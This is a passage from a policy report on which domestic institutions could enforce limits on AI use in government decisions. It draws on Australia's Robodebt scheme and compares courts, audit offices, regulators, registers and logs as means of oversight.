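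An agency would also need a way to punish the strongest states. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so an AI agency on the same model could do little to either of them. The bodies governments have created are much weaker. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, neither of which can inspect anything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports.

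Peer review of national institutions looks more feasible. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, sends experts to assess whether each country's laws and supervisors work, then publishes the results and lists countries with serious weaknesses. Reviewers of AI in government could check whether ministers must record their own criteria, whether an independent auditor can read the prompts, and whether that auditor has ever found a breach. They would not need to see cabinet discussions. But the money-laundering list puts pressure on countries because banks treat those on it with suspicion, and a poor report on how a government uses AI would put little pressure on it unless lenders or trading partners had a reason to care.

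## Which domestic institutions could enforce a limit

Other states have little ability or reason to check how a ministry uses AI, so a limit on AI's role in policy decisions depends on domestic enforcers. Because these enforcers can act only on a breach they can prove, the wording of the limit matters as much as the choice of enforcer.

### Wording that an enforcer can test

Suppose a finance ministry asks a language model to draft a regulation for people who sell second-hand goods online. The draft exempts their first €2,000 of annual sales from tax, and the minister signs it.

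An enforcer could probably never show that this ministry had broken a rule that "AI must not decide," even though that rule sounds like the strictest limit. The ministry would answer that the minister decided when she signed, and the enforcer would have to prove that she had given the figure no thought. The rule also leaves unclear whether ordinary automation is allowed. If a formula raises the exemption each year with inflation, software sets the new figure, yet hardly anyone would want to forbid that.

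If a rule requires a named official to decide and give reasons, an auditor can check the file for the name, date and reasons, and can ask the official why she set an amount at €2,000 instead of €3,000. An empty file is a breach, but a complete one doesn't prove that the official made the decision, because an AI model could have written the reasons.

The rule "No AI use without a published record and prior approval" is the easiest to test, because anyone can check the public record for an approval dated before the ministry's first prompt. But the rule covers even spelling checkers, so ministries would soon ask for one blanket approval for everything. An official who used a chatbot on her own phone would leave no record to check, and a ministry could comply fully without the minister reading anything.

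A better rule would combine parts of the last two. It could make a tax regulation invalid unless the ministry has published which official chose each rate and threshold and why, and which AI systems, if any, proposed or calculated the figures. A court could check all of this from documents. The threat of invalidity would give the ministry a strong reason to comply, but it could also hurt sellers who had relied on the exemption. The court would therefore need the power to keep a regulation in force while the ministry corrected a minor omission.

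*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, in individual decisions, automated features should never displace the criteria set by law. An enforcer can test this by comparing the program's rules with the statute. Australia's welfare law set a clear criterion, but the government used a different one for years.

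### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2020 to recover welfare payments. Bateman and Powles (2021), in *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, class it as automation, in which software applies fixed if-then rules written by people. It did not use machine learning. The cabinet made the policy decision by approving the scheme, and the decisions about individual debts were automated.

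The department had long compared tax records with the income welfare recipients declared, and its staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt it planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software took the income the employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period of employment, which was often imprecise. By law, however, a benefit depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

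Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the software would average her A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 (an invented rate), it would calculate an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total. She would legally owe nothing, but the department could add a 10% penalty to the supposed debt.

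### Five years from warning to court order

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. A February 2015 paper for ministers acknowledged that Robodebt would need legislation. By 3 March, the proposal intended for cabinet said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people responded, so averaging would probably apply to most of the others. The government still launched the full online system in September 2016.

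The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual debts, began questioning averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, issued the first of five decisions against averaging, according to Bill Shorten, a later minister for government services. The royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, The Canberra Times reports. The department did not appeal Carney's decisions, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. An appeal could have led to a court ruling against the whole scheme, whereas a loss at the tribunal affected only one debt. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key tribunal ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt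 ruling* (2023).

In an April 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended clearer letters, more help with evidence and a reassessment of debts. However, he could not order the department to stop.

Victoria Legal Aid announced a challenge in the Federal Court in February 2019. That November, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to orders that the averaged debt was unlawful. This was five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's first decision. The government ended the scheme in May 2020 and promised to repay 470,000 debts. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, including A$751 million in repayments. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

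The delay appears to have affected most of the scheme's reviews. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the welfare department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the versions of the scheme that began in early 2017 or later. About four in five reviews therefore came after the tribunal had begun to question averaging. Over its lifetime, the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. It cost the government a net A$565 million, according to a royal commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

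### The inquiry and what followed

A new government set up a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, in August 2022. It heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents and reported on 7 July 2023. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and criticised four oversight bodies, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman's office, for failing to hinder the scheme. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution.

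The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor and audit them. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the successor to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal publish significant welfare decisions so that other claimants could cite them. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected the commission's closing proposal, which was to repeal the freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents, because it wanted ministers to be able to argue freely in private. For policy decisions, that refusal may matter more than the promised reforms, since the misleading proposal for Robodebt was itself a cabinet paper. Hamilton (2023) noted that the executive could carry out most of the recommendations without legislation,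 which means a later executive could also reverse them.

The government has since replaced the tribunal, but the legal framework is still missing. In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that there was still no framework. The government then assigned the attorney-general to develop one, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Public consultation on a framework had closed in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had not said when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

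Meanwhile, automation has spread. Since November 2025, a tool has set older people's level of home-care funding from information collected by human assessors, who cannot override it. By the time of a Senate inquiry in 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating complaints. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) objects that even the new tribunal can only order another assessment by the same system. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament also passed a disability insurance bill in August 2026. According to iTnews, the bill lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Automated discretion would be harder to check than Robodebt, which followed a rule that a lawyer could read and compare with the statute.

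### Comparing the enforcers

The Australian tribunal could cancel a debt but not the scheme, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. The Federal Court could stop averaging, but only after someone sued. The table compares the main enforcers in general terms, and details vary by country.

| Institution | Who can trigger action | Records it can demand | Can it stop a decision beforehand? | Remedy | Can the executive dismiss or defund it? |
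|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional court | Senior officials or a set share of legislators; individuals in some countries | Official papers, seldom internal drafts | Sometimes, before a statute takes effect | Strikes down a law or decree | Judges are hard to dismiss, but a government may fill the court with allies |
| Ordinary court | A person or organisation with standing | The agency's record, and more if a judge orders disclosure | Sometimes, by interim order | Annuls the decision, and sometimes awards money | Judges usually have secure posts, but a government can cut legal aid |
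| Parliament | A majority or a committee | Papers and testimony, though cabinet papers often stay secret | Yes, by rejecting a law and, in some countries, a regulation | Repeals the rule, withholds money or, in parliamentary systems, removes ministers | No, but the governing party often controls the majority |
| Audit office | The auditor, often at legislators' request | Most administrative records | No | Publishes findings | Dismissal usually needs the legislature; budget cuts are possible |
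| Inspector general (US) | The inspector, often after a tip from staff | The agency's records, and outside documents by subpoena | No | Reports to the agency head and Congress, or refers a crime to prosecutors | The president can dismiss most of them |
| Data protection or AI regulator | A complaint or the regulator itself | Records and access to systems within its field | Often, if the law covers the system | Orders a halt, and can fine public bodies in some countries | EU law protects data protection authorities from dismissal; others vary |
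| Public-sector union | The union or its members | Information relevant to bargaining or a complaint | Sometimes, through bargaining or an interim order | Wins back duties, jobs or pay | No, but a government can restrict bargaining rights |

An ordinary court looks like the strongest enforcer for the second-hand sales rule. Unlike a budget cut, a tax rule eventually leads to a bill for a particular person, who then has standing to challenge it. But she may have to wait for that bill. US law, for example, generally bars suits to stop a tax before the government collects it. She would also need evidence about the model. The humanities grantees got such evidence only after a judge allowed discovery. A government that fears a ruling can concede one case and keep applying the rule to everyone who hasn't sued, as Australia did at the tribunal.

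A constitutional court could strike down the whole rule for everyone, but Albania's deputies could not get a ruling on the merits because they lacked standing. Parliament can act without an injured taxpayer bringing a case, but a government that controls a chamber can block a limit there. In Australia, opposition and independent senators passed a bill through the Senate to ensure that assessors could override the home-care tool, but by July 2026 it had not passed the lower house, which the government controls.

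An audit office could examine the tax rule without waiting for a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against its basic requirements and found that six fell short. The problems included biased results and weak control over suppliers. The court could publish these findings but could not shut the algorithms down. Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a government's policy objectives, but it could still ask how the ministry arrived at €2,000.

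Inspectors general in the United States have similar access but less protection. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

A data protection authority would have little power over the tax rule if the ministry had drafted it without personal data. A union's ability to intervene depends on whether the system affects its members' work. New York's unions won lasting protection for duties and jobs, while the general rules on human review disappeared. But staff often notice a problem first. Colleen Taylor, who worked at the Australian department, tried to raise concerns about Robodebt internally in 2017. A union could have passed such a warning to an auditor without revealing her name.

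Auditors have good access to records but cannot annul a decision. Courts can, but they often lack the records, so the obvious remedy is to let auditors take cases to court. The US Government Accountability Office can already sue if a president unlawfully withholds money that Congress has approved. An audit office with similar power over AI records could challenge the tax rule before any seller got a bill.

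### Making a limit harder to undo

New York repealed its human-review rule before any agency had to comply, so even a good enforcer may have nothing to enforce. Constitutional text is the hardest to repeal. Australia can amend its constitution only by referendum, and voters have approved eight of 45 proposals. A supermajority requirement in an ordinary statute gives much weaker protection. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 generally required two-thirds of MPs to call an early election, but in 2019 Parliament bypassed that requirement by passing another Act with a simple majority.

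A legislature can also attach conditions to funding. The US Congress could forbid the Treasury to spend anything on a tax regulation unless it has a named author and a record of AI use. Congress has used such a condition since 2011 to restrict NASA's cooperation with China. But conditions in annual spending laws lapse unless Congress renews them.

Independent appointment protects the official who enforces a limit rather than the limit itself. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. By the same reasoning, the president could dismiss the head of an American AI regulator that had a single director and similar powers.

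Letting any resident sue would fill the gap that defeated Albania's deputies. To keep such suits from blocking ordinary tax rules, legislators could limit them to cases of missing records and allow only 60 days to file. Colombia lets any citizen challenge a statute as unconstitutional. Hungary had an even broader right until 2012, when a new constitution ended it. The governing party had adopted that constitution with its two-thirds majority in parliament, so entrenching a right in a constitution offers little protection against a party that wins enough seats.

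Entrenchment also limits democratic choice, because it lets today's majority decide for future voters who will know more about AI. If models one day draft tax rules with fewer loopholes than officials do, most voters may want to use them. A constitutional ban would let a minority prevent this, and judges would have to decide what an old definition of "AI" covered. A definition from 2015 might have covered Robodebt's fixed rules but missed chatbots, while one limited to machine learning would have missed Robodebt. Together, these problems are a strong objection to entrenching bans on particular technologies.

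The objection is weaker against a duty to name the responsible official and keep records for an auditor, because voters need that information whatever technology the government uses. An entrenched duty could still become a useless formality that is hard to remove. A reasonable compromise is to entrench the duty and leave the list of covered systems to an ordinary statute with a review date.

But entrenchment would have done little to stop Robodebt. The government never repealed the rule on fortnightly income. The royal commission thought a retrospective change would certainly have met opposition in Parliament, and the proposal avoided that problem by not mentioning averaging. If a rule is harder to change, officials have more reason to evade it quietly, so an entrenched limit needs an enforcer who can see internal documents.

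### Prior approval

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm and get approval before they use it. The cabinet approved Robodebt, but on the basis of a misleading paper. The royal commission therefore recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation, and that ministers receive the relevant legal advice with them. Whoever approves the tax rule would likewise need to see the prompts and rejected drafts, because the ministry's summary could leave out how the model arrived at €2,000.

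Bateman and Powles would move approval of a government's use of AI outside the executive by requiring specific legislation to authorise it. They scored the law that governed Robodebt zero out of four on this test and eight out of 24 overall. Chaney's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require agencies to assess risks and would generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill covers administrative action, so it might not apply to an AI-drafted tax regulation.

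Existing approval systems show how hard it is to choose the right scope. Since 2020 Canada has required federal agencies to publish an impact assessment before using software to make or support many administrative decisions. Each agency fills in its own questionnaire, and the answers determine how strict the other safeguards are. That keeps the workload manageable but gives agencies a reason to understate the impact. In 2022 San Diego's council began requiring its own approval for the city's surveillance technologies, but it narrowed the rule in 2024 after officials complained about the backlog of technologies awaiting review. A finance ministry could avoid a similar backlog by seeking approval only for systems that propose rates, thresholds or exemptions.

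### Registers and logs

Outsiders can use a public register to learn which systems to ask about, but agencies often fail to fill it in. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Freedom of information law requires agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, one agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true if the agency did not count a calculator as AI, which is why the commissioner wants agencies to disclose simple calculators as well as machine learning.

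Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but the register held only 33 records by January 2025. Leaving a system off the register did not invalidate its decisions in either country. The finance ministry would have a much stronger reason to publish an entry for the second-hand sales rule if the rule had no effect until the entry appeared.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious, independent register that would link each AI agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check the agent's authority each time the agent acted. This could stop an unregistered agent from paying a tax refund. It would do less to stop a minister from adopting a draft unread, because a registered system may have written the draft. Testing the idea in practice is among the paper's open questions.

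Logs would help an enforcer find out what happened in a particular case. Landau and colleagues want agencies to record each version of a system and its data so that a challenged decision can be reproduced from the same inputs. That is straightforward for Robodebt's arithmetic. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may withdraw it, so the finance ministry would have to save the prompts and answers. The ministry could not leave this to the supplier, since Anthropic, for one, cannot see the military's prompts. Landau and colleagues also say that contractors should not be able to use trade secrets to block a challenge.

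There is less evidence on mandatory logs than on registers. In Robodebt, an inquiry used emails and legal advice to establish who had known what, but it began only after the scheme had ended. A log would shorten that delay only if an auditor could read it while the system was still in use.

### A single regulator

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator that could order a system withdrawn. In November 2026 Australia's Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, called for compulsory audits, a public list of systems, and an independent overseer with power to inspect and investigate automated decisions, according to Tin Tức. A single body could hire specialists that a small audit office could not afford, and people would know where to complain.

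A single regulator would also give a hostile government only one body to weaken. Australia's previous government, according to the government that replaced it, cut off funding for a council that advised on administrative decisions and tried to abolish the information commissioner's office. Having several bodies did not stop Robodebt either, because those that examined the scheme either could not halt it or did not try. A new regulator would therefore need protected funding and the power to suspend a system for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while a court considered the case. With that power, it could have suspended Robodebt when Carney issued his first decision in March 2017, before most of the reviews took place.
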